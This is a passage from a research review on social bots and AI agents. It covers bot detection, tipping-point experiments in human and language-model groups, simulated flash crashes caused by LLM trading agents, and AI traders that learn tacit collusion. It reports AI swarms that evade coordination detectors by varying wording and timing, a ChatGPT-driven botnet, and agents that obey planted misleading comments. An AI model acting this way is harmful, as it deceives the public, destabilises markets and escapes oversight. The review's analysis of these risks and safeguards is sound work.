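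Twitter removed many bot accounts in July 2018. Silva and Proksch used this purge to study which politicians in the European Union had bot followers, and found that the radical right lost the most followers, according to *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires*. The result concerns apparent popularity, which can matter if journalists take follower numbers as a sign of support. It doesn't show whether the debate became calmer or more accurate, because an account can inflate a politician's follower count without posting.

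A before-and-after study of debate would also have to account for the detector's errors. In the example of 10,000 accounts, a platform that removed every flagged account would remove 950 people along with 450 bots. If the debate then became quieter, the loss of those people might be the reason. Shao and colleagues warn that even one wrongly suspended account can raise justified concerns about censorship.

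### Detection since language models

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write posts. Yang and Menczer found the network because some accounts had, by mistake, posted messages in which the model identified itself as an AI. Programs that detect machine-written text could not reliably distinguish the accounts from human ones, but the accounts could still be identified by their coordinated behaviour.

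Coordination may become harder to spot too. Detectors of coordinated accounts look for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence, such as identical wording or simultaneous posts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that language-model agents can avoid this by varying their slang and posting times while pursuing a common aim. Their forecast rests on reasoning rather than a test of a detector. It could be too pessimistic if accounts that run on the same model share habits their operators don't notice, as copies of a model did in the prediction-market experiment.

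If a detector becomes less accurate, it can hide growth in the number of bots. Suppose that the share of bots in the debate of 10,000 accounts doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, but the detector now catches only 45 per cent of them. It still flags 450 bots, but it wrongly flags 900 people instead of 950. The reported share of bots therefore falls from 14 to 13.5 per cent while the true share doubles. A steady or falling bot count since 2023 would be weak evidence that bots had not become more common, unless somebody had rechecked the detector against known language-model accounts. Such checks have become harder for outsiders because in 2023 Twitter ended free access to the data on which most of this research relied.

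Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that by 2026 there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous groups of AI agents running influence operations at scale. They expect operations that combine people and AI to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement while models translate and vary the messages. They cite a 2025 study by Wack and colleagues of one state-backed campaign, which published more articles after adopting AI. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

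Such mixed operations don't fit the two categories, bot and person, that detectors were built to separate. If one employee approves posts that a model has drafted for 50 accounts, a person has decided to publish every post, but the accounts look to readers like 50 independent people. A detector may label the accounts as bots or as people, and a researcher couldn't learn from either label that one employee controls them all.

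## Experiments on tipping points in groups of people and language models

Researchers who study real platforms have to guess which accounts are bots. In an experiment, they can plant the unusual participants themselves, vary their number, and see how everyone else responds. Many of these experiments are about conventions, which are arbitrary habits that people keep because others do, such as driving on the right. Someone who breaks a convention alone is usually worse off. But if enough members of a group commit to an alternative regardless of what the others do, the rest may switch too. The critical mass is the share of committed members needed for this switch.

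### Naming a face for ten cents

Earlier estimates of the critical mass ranged from 10 per cent, in simulations, to almost 40 per cent, in observational work on gender conventions. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured it directly in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired the members of a group at random, showed both players the same picture of a face every time, and asked them to type a name for it simultaneously. Players then saw their partner's answer but could not tell who the partner was.

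According to the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), players gained ten cents each time they matched their current partner and lost ten cents each time they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. They earned nothing extra for agreement across the whole group, but every group soon settled on one name.

Confederates working for the researchers then began to enter a different name, such as "Mary", and kept using it until the end. They made up less than 25 per cent of the members in five groups and between 25 and 31 per cent in the other five. In the groups with fewer confederates, an average of only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name in the last round, while 72 to 100 per cent adopted it in the groups with more. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate changed the outcome. If the number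 of confederates had no effect, the chance of all five successes falling in the five groups with the larger minorities would be 1 in 252.

With ten groups, the experiment could locate the threshold only roughly. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, a difference between five and six people in a group of 24. In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Centola said that a minority of 24 per cent has little visible effect. No group in the experiment had a minority of that size, so he was presumably relying on the researchers' model of how players choose.

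In that model, a player uses whichever name most of her last 12 partners used. This rule correctly predicted about 80 per cent of the players' choices, and it produces a tipping point. If 20 per cent of a large group are confederates and a coin toss decides ties, the chance that most of a player's last 12 partners used the new name is about 1 per cent. The few players who switch make the new name slightly more common, which leads a few more to switch, but the process stops with less than 2 per cent of the others converted. With 24 per cent confederates it stops at about 7 per cent, but with 25 per cent it continues until nearly everyone has switched. This calculation puts the threshold at 24.2 per cent, the same as in the researchers' simulations of large groups.

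The threshold changes with the players' memory and preferences. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, it was a little above 10 per cent when players remembered four rounds, and 40 per cent when they remembered 100. When players valued the new name twice as highly as the old one, a minority of less than 10 per cent was enough. Centola and colleagues therefore don't expect the 25 per cent threshold to be universal. The evidence that this game has a tipping point is much stronger than the evidence for where the tipping point would be in any other setting.

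### The same game with language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a similar game, usually in groups of 24 agents running on the same model. In each round, two agents each picked a letter from a randomly ordered list. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included a record of its last five rounds. With ten letters to choose from, groups of all four models tested eventually agreed on one letter, and three of the four did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

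The winning letter was not a matter of chance. In a simpler version with only Q and M, all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M, even though Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 first moves, which is statistically indistinguishable from half.

Ashery and colleagues traced this bias to the third round. Agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just produced a match, and nearly always switched after a mismatch in the first round. The bias appeared among agents that had failed to match twice. Those that had played M and then Q, while their partners played Q and then M, chose M 85 per cent of the time. Those with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. This gave M a small lead, which grew as more agents had successful rounds with it.

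Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must also test models in groups, because testing agents in isolation easily misses such a bias. A test that asks an agent only for its first choice would certainly miss it. But the asymmetry is present in each agent, so a tester could find it by giving one agent a series of invented histories. Predicting the winner would still require simulating the group. Llama 3.1's second-round choices, for example, leaned very slightly towards Q, the letter that lost every time.

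The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always played the other.

| Model | Groups that settled on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
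| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes closest to the human result. It also has the weakest evidence of bias, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. In the Llama 2 groups, committed agents had to make up two-thirds of the group to overturn M. Llama 3.1 groups that started in agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents. These groups would probably never have agreed on Q on their own, but an operator might impose a rule of this kind, see every agent follow it at first, and then find that they had all dropped it without any attack.

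Some of the differences between models may come from the set-up. The Llama 3 agents played in groups of 48 and remembered only three rounds, and a shorter memory lowers the threshold in Centola and colleagues' model. Each Llama 3 threshold also comes from three runs, compared with ten for the other models.

The wording of the prompt may matter too. It described 100 rounds with "Player 2", although each agent's partner changed from round to round. If the partner were always the same, a mismatch would be a good reason to infer that the partner had switched and to switch too. The people in the 2018 experiment could see that there were other players. Ashery and colleagues also found biased agreement with two other prompts, but both also described a game between two players.

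All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and their thresholds differ so much that they are a poor guide to the thresholds of newer models. The more durable result is that a group's resistance to change depends on the model it runs on and the convention it has reached. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are successive versions from one developer, but overturning M took 12.5 per cent of the group with one and 42 per cent with the other, so a routine model update could make a group much easier or harder to tip.

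### Simulated bots and people who fall silent

The simulation of online debate in *Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross, Pilz and colleagues, 2019) produced a much lower figure. Bots making up 2 to 4 per cent of a network could be enough to change which opinion seemed dominant in two out of three cases.

The simulation uses the spiral of silence, a theory that the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann published in 1974. According to this theory, people who feel outnumbered stop expressing their opinion, which makes others who agree with them feel outnumbered too. *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (Cabrera, Ross and colleagues, 2021) reuses the simulation's rules for ordinary users and describes them in detail. Each user holds one of two opinions and never changes it. At every step, she compares how many of her contacts openly agree and disagree with her.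 If two agree and four disagree, her confidence falls. Once it drops below her personal threshold for self-censorship, she goes silent, and her contacts no longer count her in their own comparisons.

This is a feedback loop, but every simulated user starts with an equal chance of holding either opinion, so a small push can decide which side falls silent. Because the same rules apply to both sides, each opinion should win about half of the runs even without bots. If "two out of three" counts every run that the bots' side won, the bots changed the result in only about one run in six.

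Cabrera and colleagues found that their version of the model was most sensitive to this even split. When one side started with less than about 30 per cent of the users, almost all of that side fell silent, even without bots. Bots supporting the smaller side in such a debate would probably have to make up far more than 4 per cent of users.

Other assumptions also help keep the figure low. Users in the model judge opinion only from their contacts, with no polls or news reports to correct them. They give equal weight to every contact who speaks and cannot discount an account that looks like a bot. Ross and colleagues note that the result also depends on where the bots sit in the network and how densely it is connected. Denser networks produce a stronger spiral.

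The original network had no communities, meaning clusters of users with more links to each other than to outsiders. Cabrera and colleagues added communities but kept the total number of links the same. The losing opinion was more likely to survive somewhere when the network had many small communities or few links between communities. They gave every community an even mix of opinions, but people in real communities tend to agree with each other, which would probably protect minority views even more. These simulations contained no bots, so they don't show how many more bots it would take to tip a divided network.

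Simulations also give conflicting results about which users a bot operator should target. In Ross and colleagues' model, the best-connected user determined the final consensus in 60 to 70 per cent of runs, which suggests that central positions are valuable. But *Information Pollution by Social Bots* (2019) reports that bots did more damage when they targeted random users than when they targeted the best-connected ones. These results imply opposite answers about which accounts a platform should protect. Both may be correct for their own models, because the 2019 paper models the quality of the information that spreads rather than people's willingness to speak.

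### Random bots that helped people coordinate

Bots can also help a group that is stuck. Suppose four people stand in a line, and each must choose red or green so that no neighbours match. They have chosen red, green, green and red, so the two in the middle clash. Neither gains by switching, because each would then clash with the person at their end of the line. If a bot that occasionally picks a colour at random takes the third person's place, it may switch to red. It then clashes with the fourth person, who can solve the problem by switching to green.

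Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested this idea in an experiment with groups of people. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that bots with a small amount of randomness, placed in central positions, helped groups coordinate faster, especially when solutions were hard to find. The bots also reduced conflicts between pairs of humans elsewhere in the network, and helped even when participants knew they were dealing with machines.

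More humanlike bots did worse in another study that Tsvetkova and colleagues review. Bots trained on human behaviour adapted slowly in a cooperative game about forming groups, and mixed groups of people and bots performed worse than groups of only people or only bots. Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that a little randomness can help when a group may get stuck on a poor solution. The same randomness is a risk when the group already has a good solution. In the Llama 3 groups that had agreed on Q, one agent that persistently departed from the convention was enough to overturn it, although that agent did not act at random.

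### From a shared label to a public debate

Centola and colleagues suggest that their findings could help explain how paid government posters influence Chinese social media, or how standards of civility change on Facebook. Schroeder and colleagues go further and expect groups of AI agents to create a false impression of consensus, since people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think. They say these harms depend on how platforms rank, moderate and make money from posts. Baronchelli is an author of their article and of both naming-game papers, so the article is not independent support for the experiments.

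Players in the naming game had good reason to give in, because they had no attachment to a name for a stranger's face and lost money whenever they held out. Centola and colleagues partly address this objection with a simulation in which players valued the old convention twice as highly as the new one, and a committed minority could still win. But the simulation assumes that enough successful matches will outweigh a player's attachment. A person who thinks a war is wrong is unlikely to call it right because a quarter of the replies do, though she may stop saying that it is wrong. The spiral-of-silence model is therefore closer to a political argument than the naming game is, even though its figure of 2 to 4 per cent is less reliable than the game's 25 per cent.

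Exposure also works differently online. The game pairs players at random, so a minority of 25 per cent supplies about a quarter of the answers each player sees. When exposure is as uneven as it was in the Russian campaign of 2016, a few people might see a false majority every day while nearly everyone else's exposure stays far below any threshold. The players in the experiment had only one group, but most people belong to several, and someone who meets a new norm in an online forum can still find support for the old one at work or at home.

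Suspecting that some players are bots should make little difference in the naming game, because matching a bot earns the same ten cents as matching a person. In a debate, many similar posts are persuasive mainly as evidence of what other people think, so readers who believe the accounts are fake have no reason to be swayed by them. Experiments on cooperation partly support this distinction. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that a few undercover bots that always cooperate can make people cooperate more, but that mixed groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups of people alone. However, Schroeder and colleagues point out that some bot operators may welcome exposure, because it leads people to doubt genuine accounts too.

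The naming game is a closer model of software agents that have to agree on something, such as a message format or a reference price. These agents benefit from matching and may have no other group to turn to. They can also change conventions quickly. Except with Llama 3, Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if the group switched within 30 rounds, which would take one minute if each round took two seconds. However, matching was their agents' only task, and every group ran on a single model. Agents in a group that mixed Llama 3.1 with Claude would respond differently to the same history, and we can't tell from the single-model thresholds whether that would make the group harder to tip.

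## Simulated markets traded by AI agents

In a simulated market, researchers can start a crash among 400 AI agents and repeat it hundreds of times to see how the agents react, which nobody can do on a real exchange. The researchers also set the asset's true value, so they can measure exactly how much the price differs from it.

### How to build a market in a computer

A simulated market needs a rule that turns orders into prices. Simulations can keep a full order book, but many use a simpler rule. In Wang and Saxena's market for a single stock priced at $100, the price moves each second in proportion to the net number of shares sold. In calm conditions, net sales of 300 shares lower the price by 12 cents. This effect grows up to fivefold as the price becomes more volatile, which imitates buyers leaving the order book.

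The background traders in this simulation are value traders, who know the share is worth $100 and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that. This rule determines how far selling lowers the price. If someone sells 200 shares a second, the price falls until the value traders buy 200 a second, which happens at $97.50. In the simulation, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, lowers the price by 2.6 per cent, and selling 220,000 over five minutes lowers it by 9.2 per cent. Wang and Saxena chose the larger sale to resemble the crash of 2010, so the 9.2 per cent fall is an assumption, and the experiment measures how much AI agents add to that fall.

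Each simulated agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, about as long as one published trading agent takes to reach one. The agents decide at staggered times. To avoid thousands of calls to a language model, the researchers first recorded how often each model bought or sold in a range of situations, then had the agents buy and sell at those frequencies. They counted a run as a flash crash if the price fell at least 5 per cent below $100 within the simulated hour, and ran each set-up 50 times with different random noise.

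### Three models and a false headline

Wang and Saxena tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each on 324 decisions. Each prompt described a stock, its recent prices and a position of 300 shares, which the agent had either just bought or held at a 3 per cent loss. Half the prompts also included an unsourced headline about an SEC investigation into the company's accounts.

| Model | Sold after the headline | Highest rate of selling without it | Fall in the 2010-sized crash with 400 agents |
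|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% | 0% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 89% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 33% | 10.8% |

When the models sold in response to the headline, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Without the headline, they traded differently from one another. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek usually sold if the price had dropped 6 per cent and its position was losing money. Gemini also sold some losing positions, but it often bought after a fall if it had just bought its existing shares.

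The models also reacted differently to real hoaxes. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90 per cent of decisions on the false reports of explosions at the White House and the Pentagon. Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions on those reports, and nearly always wrote that the report needed confirmation. But all three models sold everything on the fake Emulex press release.

A famous hoax is a poor test of a model's judgement if the model's training data covered it. When the tweet about the White House named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in only 28 per cent of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When the tweet used "the President" instead of his name, Gemini sold in 96 per cent of decisions.

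In the simulated market, the false SEC headline lowered the price by only 0.1 per cent when there were no agents. It caused a flash crash in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 per cent with 150, 92 per cent with 200 and 100 per cent with 300. The figures for the other two models were within 8 percentage points of these.

Part of the jump, which looks like a tipping point, comes from defining a crash as a 5 per cent fall. If each additional agent deepens the average fall a little, nearly all runs will cross the 5 per cent line at about the same number of agents, even though the market changes only gradually. This crash also doesn't require the agents to react to each other, because they all react to the headline.

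The speed of selling matters more than the number of shares sold. Four hundred agents together hold 120,000 shares, the same number as in the ten-minute sale that lowered the price by 2.6 per cent. When they sold after the headline, the price fell by 9.6 per cent. Their orders arrived within about four minutes, and at that pace even a steady stream of sales would lower the price by about 6 per cent. The rest of the fall probably comes from the agents selling in blocks of 300 shares, which sometimes bunch together, in a market where each sale moves the price more as volatility rises.

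### Agents that sell because the price is falling

The same kind of feedback as in the toy market appears when there is no headline and agents react only to the price. The market by itself easily absorbed a sale of 120,000 shares, but the same sale became a flash crash in 32 per cent of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94 per cent with 300. With Gemini, it took 800 agents to reach 92 per cent, because some bought while others sold. Luna's agents had no effect at any number.

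In the 2010-sized crash, the fall deepened from 9.2 per cent to 13.8 per cent with 200 DeepSeek agents, 17.3 per cent with 400 and 23.7 per cent with 800. In one run with 400 agents, the agents made most of their sales near the end of the original seller's programme, when the price was already about $91. Those sales pushed it to $82. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9 per cent, because they sold sooner and the value traders had less time to absorb each round of sales.

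Each selling rate rests on nine answers from the model, so Wang and Saxena redrew the nine answers at random 30 times to see how much the results varied. The 17.3 per cent figure changed little, with most values between 15.8 and 18.1. But with 800 Gemini agents, the share of runs in which the smaller sale caused a crash ranged from none to all, depending on the draw. The study therefore establishes that a model that sells when prices fall can nearly double a large crash, but not how many Gemini agents would be dangerous.

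### Which halts and loss limits worked

The researchers then added various safeguards to the market or the agents. One was an exchange rule, the American price band for individual stocks, set here at 5 per cent with its five-minute pause. The others were part of the agents' own trading systems but outside the language model. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | 2010-sized crash |
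|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, for comparison | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange price band and pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source needed for headlines | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit that stops the agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange never paused trading in 300 headline runs. The agents' sales were spread over four minutes, so the average that defines the band fell with the price and kept the price inside it. For example, if the price slides evenly from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the average over the last five minutes is $96.80 and the lower edge of the band is $91.96, just below the price. In the 2010-sized crash, the price fell faster and trading paused about twice per run, which removed roughly half of the damage the agents added.

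The freeze worked best. It blocked the agents' orders for ten minutes as soon as the price fell unusually far within one minute. The threshold was low, roughly 0.2 per cent given this market's normal noise, so a few agents selling close together could trigger it. The freeze also stopped only the agents, so the value traders kept buying, which they could not do during a market-wide pause.

The effect of a loss limit depended on what agents did when they reached it. Agents that stopped trading after losing 3 per cent could no longer deepen a fall. When agents instead had a stop-loss that sold their shares at the same 3 per cent, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half, because each round of sales pushed more agents past the threshold.

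Checking headlines against a second source completely prevented the crash caused by the headline, but had no effect on agents that sold because of the price. The check also had to work for nearly all agents. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash in 88 per cent of runs.

One drawback of these safeguards was that the freeze was triggered even in calm markets, on average 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents, whose trades moved the price more. Wang and Saxena also tested true bad news, in which the share's value fell by 8 per cent. Unprotected agents pushed the price about another 10 per cent below the new value, so agents with the freeze and loss limit did better for their owners. But whenever the safeguards were used, every agent had them and they always worked as designed. The table therefore doesn't show what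 would happen if half the owners removed them because they thought halting hurt profits.

### A run on a fund

*Ex Machina*, a study for the European Central Bank by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared language models with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. Both played investors in a mutual fund that gets into difficulty if too many people withdraw at once.

The fund has 50 investors. Thirty can redeem their shares early, and the other 20 always stay. Redeeming pays 1. To pay it, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells in a hurry, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

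2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the economy. With θ at 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, but only 0.79 if the 29 others do. It pays exactly 1 when 20 redeem. An investor who expects fewer than 20 redemptions should therefore stay, and one who expects more should leave.

When θ is below 0.5, every agent should redeem whatever the others do, and when θ exceeds a threshold slightly above 0.75, every agent should stay. Both kinds of AI did so. Between these thresholds, theory allows either a full run or no run, because each agent does best by redeeming if it expects the others to redeem and by staying if it expects them to stay.

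After 500,000 training rounds, the Q-learners in this middle range all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. At that threshold, staying becomes more profitable than redeeming for an agent that assumes each of the others is equally likely to do either.

The Q-learners did much worse when Anand and colleagues introduced a risk of default. The fund paid the full return of 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, with the same deduction for redemptions. Average payoffs did not change, so a player who cares only about the average should behave as before. But the Q-learners kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85, well into the range where staying is better whatever the others do.

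To see why, suppose θ is 0.8. If nobody redeems, staying pays 1.6 on average. A Q-learner's new estimate is 90 per cent of its old one plus 10 per cent of the latest payoff. Five defaults in a row shrink an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, which is below the certain payoff of 1, so the agent switches to redeeming. Such a run happens only once in several thousand rounds, but the training is long. After switching, the agent rarely stays in the fund, so it rarely learns that its estimate is too low. Its redemptions also reduce what the remaining investors receive, which lowers their estimates too. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones as well.

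The effect depends on how the agents are trained. Agents that learned more slowly took longer to start redeeming, and agents that never stopped experimenting would have kept more accurate estimates. Anand and colleagues think endless experimenting is unrealistic because it costs money. The agents were also much less likely to redeem when a default caused a smaller loss and the average return stayed the same.

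### Why the language models scattered

The language-model investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek-R1 given the same prompt, which included the payoff formula. In the middle range, some redeemed and some stayed. The researchers had set the model's randomness to its minimum, so the copies differed only through tiny numerical variations between runs.

Anand and colleagues used another language model to classify each copy's written reasoning. Some copies expected the others to stay because that was best for everybody. Others expected them to play safe, or gave both choices equal odds. Each view is defensible and the prompt favoured none of them, so small variations determined which a copy adopted. A model's written reasoning is not always the true cause of its answer, but here the stated beliefs matched the decisions. Default risk made almost no difference, because the copies calculated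 the average payoff instead of learning from bad luck.

The scatter disappeared when each investor received a slightly different private estimate of θ instead of the true value. Every copy then reasoned that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cut-off, and calculated nearly the same cut-off. When θ was 0.55, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed, but only because their estimates differed. The Q-learners, by contrast, redeemed more often than theory predicts when the estimates were imprecise, though the differences between their estimates prevented a complete run.

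Kazinnik concluded in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Q&A* (2025) that language models are the safer choice if the aim is financial stability. In the flash-crash experiment, language models sold together and brought down the price, but that study posed a different problem. In the fund study, an investor's best choice depended on what 29 others would do, and the prompt contained no clue about that. The flash-crash prompt didn't mention other agents, and an alarming headline gave every copy the same reason to sell.

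The results agree where the problems overlap. The fund investors used a common rule once they had private estimates, and if all 30 had received the same false estimate, the rule would presumably have led them all to the same decision. In the flash-crash experiment, the models disagreed when they had only a price as information, and Gemini's agents, which disagreed most among themselves, amplified price falls less than DeepSeek's. Copies of a language model therefore seem most likely to act together when they share a clear signal, and least likely when they must guess each other's intentions.

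The studies also differed in timing. The fund investors decided only once, so those who stayed could not react to a partial run. The trading agents saw the price again every four minutes, after other agents' sales had moved it. Neither study mixed Q-learners with language models, though Kazinnik named this as a next step.

### Speculators that learn to make a bubble

In both of those simulations, the agents lost money from the disorder they caused. The finance professors Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have studied AI speculators that profit from such disorder. These speculators also learn by trial and error, and they have better information about the asset than other traders.

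In Dou, Goldstein and Ji's *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, AI speculators learned to trade less aggressively against each other and so earned more than they would have under competition. Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the reason depended on how much random noise the market had. When there was little noise, they learned that aggressive trading would push the price past a threshold and provoke the others to retaliate. When there was a lot, they gave up aggressive trading after a few bad results. Both outcomes make the market less liquid, which harms it slowly rather than causing a sudden failure.

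The follow-up study gave the programs the ability to anticipate how a trade today would change the market they faced later. It also added trend-followers, investors who buy because the price has risen. Suppose good news makes a $100 share worth $102. The speculators buy together until it costs $104, the trend-followers join in and lift it to $106, and the speculators sell to them as the price falls back to $102. Goldstein (2026) calls the second half of this pattern a "crash-like reversal". The pattern can also run in the other direction, starting with an exaggerated fall.

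Dou (2026) explains in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* why such a scheme is hard to sustain. Once the bubble is large, each speculator does best by selling before the others. If no bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who failed to cooperate. The programs nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating, and when there was a lot of trend-following, they settled on strategies that destabilised the price.

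A safeguard against errors would not fix this, because these programs were working as intended. Goldstein argues that rules against collusion and manipulation, which rely on detecting communication or intent, may fail for the same reason. But the scheme depends on other traders losing money, and the simulated trend-followers keep chasing prices however much they lose. Real ones would eventually run out of money or change their strategy. The simulation also runs in its own time steps, so it is unclear whether a real reversal would take minutes or weeks. The result is therefore better evidence that AI traders could learn to make prices unstable than that they could cause a flash crash.

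### Whether language models trade like people

Studies disagree about whether language models chase trends and produce bubbles in simulated markets. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a laboratory market in which people regularly produce bubbles and crashes. The language models mostly kept prices near the asset's true value, and their final results varied less than those of human traders. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), however, the agents expected recent price rises to continue, gave the most weight to the latest ones, and produced bubbles.

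Newer or larger models don't necessarily resolve the conflicting results. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), models traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post offers, and the smallest model produced the most efficient market and the most human-like trading. Different set-ups may explain some of the conflicts. Lopez-Lira (2025) has published an open-source simulation that could help compare these set-ups, since it pits language-model traders against value investors, trend-followers, contrarians and market makers.

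Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied how similar models are to each other rather than to humans. They gave seven models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the price and the share's true value. The remaining behaviour, which should have been idiosyncratic to each model, was correlated between models, and more so between more capable ones. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies.

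The researchers estimate that averaging over an unlimited number of models would only halve the variance of this leftover behaviour. In the earlier formula, a crowd of different models is equivalent to about two independent traders. The link with capability is less certain than it looks because the 21 pairs the researchers compared came from only seven models, so one unusual model would affect six of the comparisons.

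Ross and colleagues then put three models in a simulated market where the share's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90. The agents saw an imprecise estimate of this value, and the other traders bought and sold at random. The more agents there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. Acting alike helped here, as it did among the currency algorithms.

The result reversed when every agent also read eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In a market made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. The most capable of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time.

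The comments told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured obedience. An agent that trusts its sources would also trade on that figure, and the experiment had no honest comments to contradict the false ones. The outcome was closer to a wrong price that lasts as long as the misinformation does than to a sudden collapse. Ross and colleagues' results support the idea that shared information determines whether similar agents help or harm a market. They don't establish that replacing one model with a better one makes a market less stable, because the simulated market included only three models, from two companies.

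### How far the results carry over

The agent numbers in the flash-crash experiment apply to a small market, in which selling $12 million of stock over ten minutes moves the price by 2.6 per cent. Wang and Saxena found that the number of agents needed to cause a crash grows roughly in proportion to the market's depth. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash after the headline in every run. That is about 1 per cent of the agent-run accounts that one American broker reported in September 2026, but those 1,500 accounts would all have to hold the same stock and read the same headline.

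The agents' share of trading matters as well as their number. With twice as many value traders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, although 400 still did. Ross and colleagues' largest pricing errors came from markets that contained only the agents and a market maker. Such markets are useful for finding a mechanism but do not resemble any exchange.

Giving every agent the same instructions exaggerates the danger, but varying the instructions does not remove it. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents five different investor personalities, the share of headline runs that crashed with 200 DeepSeek agents fell from about 92 to 4 per cent, but with 400 agents every run still crashed. Mixed personalities also made crashes more likely with Luna, which had ignored price changes but began to sell in response to them when the prompt described a momentum trader. With 400 Luna agents, the smaller sale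 then led to a crash in every run. Mixing the three models hardly changed the response to the headline, but it reduced the deepest fall in the 2010-sized crash from 17.3 to 12.8 per cent.

The results are most sensitive to the assumption that orders arrive together. When each agent had its own decision interval, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13 per cent of headline runs, compared with all of them when orders arrived together. With 600 agents, the figure was 97 per cent. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented all crashes with 200 agents but none with 400. Real agents don't all act on the same schedule, and many brokers split large orders, so the true thresholds are probably higher than the headline figures, although a faster model could lower them.

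Because the market has no order book, it also can't reproduce some features of real crashes, such as prices that jump across a gap in the waiting orders.

The biggest gap in these simulations is the lack of firms that adapt. Goldstein argues that experiments on AI agents carry over to real markets more easily than experiments on people, because the programs can't distinguish an experiment from a real market. That may be true of the programs, but the traders around them would behave differently in a real market. In Wang and Saxena's market, the value traders know that the share is worth $100, never run out of money and never panic. Without them the price would not recover within minutes, and in the 2010 flash crash many of the firms that usually bought withdrew.

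Real firms would also notice that hundreds of agents sell on the same kind of headline. Some would keep cash ready to buy from them, which would make the price fall less. Others would sell as soon as the headline appeared and wait for the agents to push the price lower, as traders did ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987.

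## AI agents already in use: observations, surveys and official assessments

Since January 2026, researchers have been able to observe a large group of language-model agents outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents. They can't observe agents in financial markets in the same way, because public trade records don't show what kind of program placed an order. Most of what outsiders know about trading agents comes from counts of accounts and from surveys in which firms describe their own systems.

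### A social network for AI agents

Moltbook copies the design of Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities and comment and vote on each other's posts, and the feed can rank posts by votes. The agents run on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model read and post on the site by itself. Each agent's owner describes its personality in a file. The agent runs at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, and each time it checks the site and decides whether to write anything.

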